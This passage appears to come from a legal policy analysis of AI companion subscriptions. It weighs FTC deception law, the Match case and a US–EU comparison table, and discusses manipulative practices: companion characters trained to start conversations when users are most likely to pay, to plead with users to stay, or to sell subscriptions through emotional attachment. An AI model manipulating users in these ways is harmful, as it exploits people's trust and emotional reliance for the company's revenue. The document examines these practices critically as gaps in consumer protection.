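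Customers can judge only part of what they get from an AI companion, which weakens the case some people make for leaving the problem to the market. The FTC says in its statement that it looks closely before bringing a deception case over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because a seller who lies loses repeat customers. A monthly companion subscription is fairly cheap and customers renew it often, but parts of it are hard to judge. A customer knows whether she felt better after a conversation, but she can't easily tell whether the company trained her companion to start it when she was most likely to pay.

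Another argument is that existing law is enough. The bans on deception and unfairness are flexible, and the FTC has used them against several AI companies that exaggerated what their products could do. A separate American law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. New rules would add costs, which may be hardest on small companies, and could become outdated as the products change.

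The Match case is the best evidence against this. The FTC had internal figures on hundreds of thousands of subscriptions and spent six years on the case, but still got no ruling on the romantic messages. The court also rejected the FTC's claim for equitable monetary relief on four counts. Figueroa explains that the Supreme Court had by then limited the agency's power to obtain money in such cases. The FTC can still write specific rules on deceptive or unfair practices, but this is slow. Individual customers can't sue under the FTC Act and must rely on state law.

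### What the rules leave out

The table shows how existing American and European law would probably treat five practices that affect adult users.

| Practice | American law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about price, features or privacy | Deceptive | Misleading |
| Passing off a paid recommendation as a friend's advice | Deceptive if it affects users' choices | Misleading if it affects users' choices |
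| Pleading with a user to stay | Possibly unfair, but the harm is hard to prove | Possibly aggressive, if it changes what users do |
| Training a character to keep people subscribed without telling them | Unsettled | Unsettled, with no specific duty to disclose the training |
| Using a character the user loves to sell its own subscription openly | Usually allowed | Usually allowed, unless the pressure is excessive |

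Existing law is fairly strong on the first two practices, provided that someone detects them and has the resources to bring a case. It becomes less certain as the company relies less on false statements and more on the relationship. Neither the American companion laws described above nor the EU's identity notice requires a company to disclose what it has trained a character to do. The California and New York laws impose only limited duties, and they exclude customer service bots.

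Open selling through a character may be the hardest practice to regulate, because better information would not change much. A Replika user knows that the company wants her to subscribe, and she can see the price. But the request comes from a character she has confided in for a year, so she may find it hard to refuse. A duty of loyalty could limit what the company may ask of such a user, but lawmakers have so far been much more willing to require more reminders that the companion is an AI.
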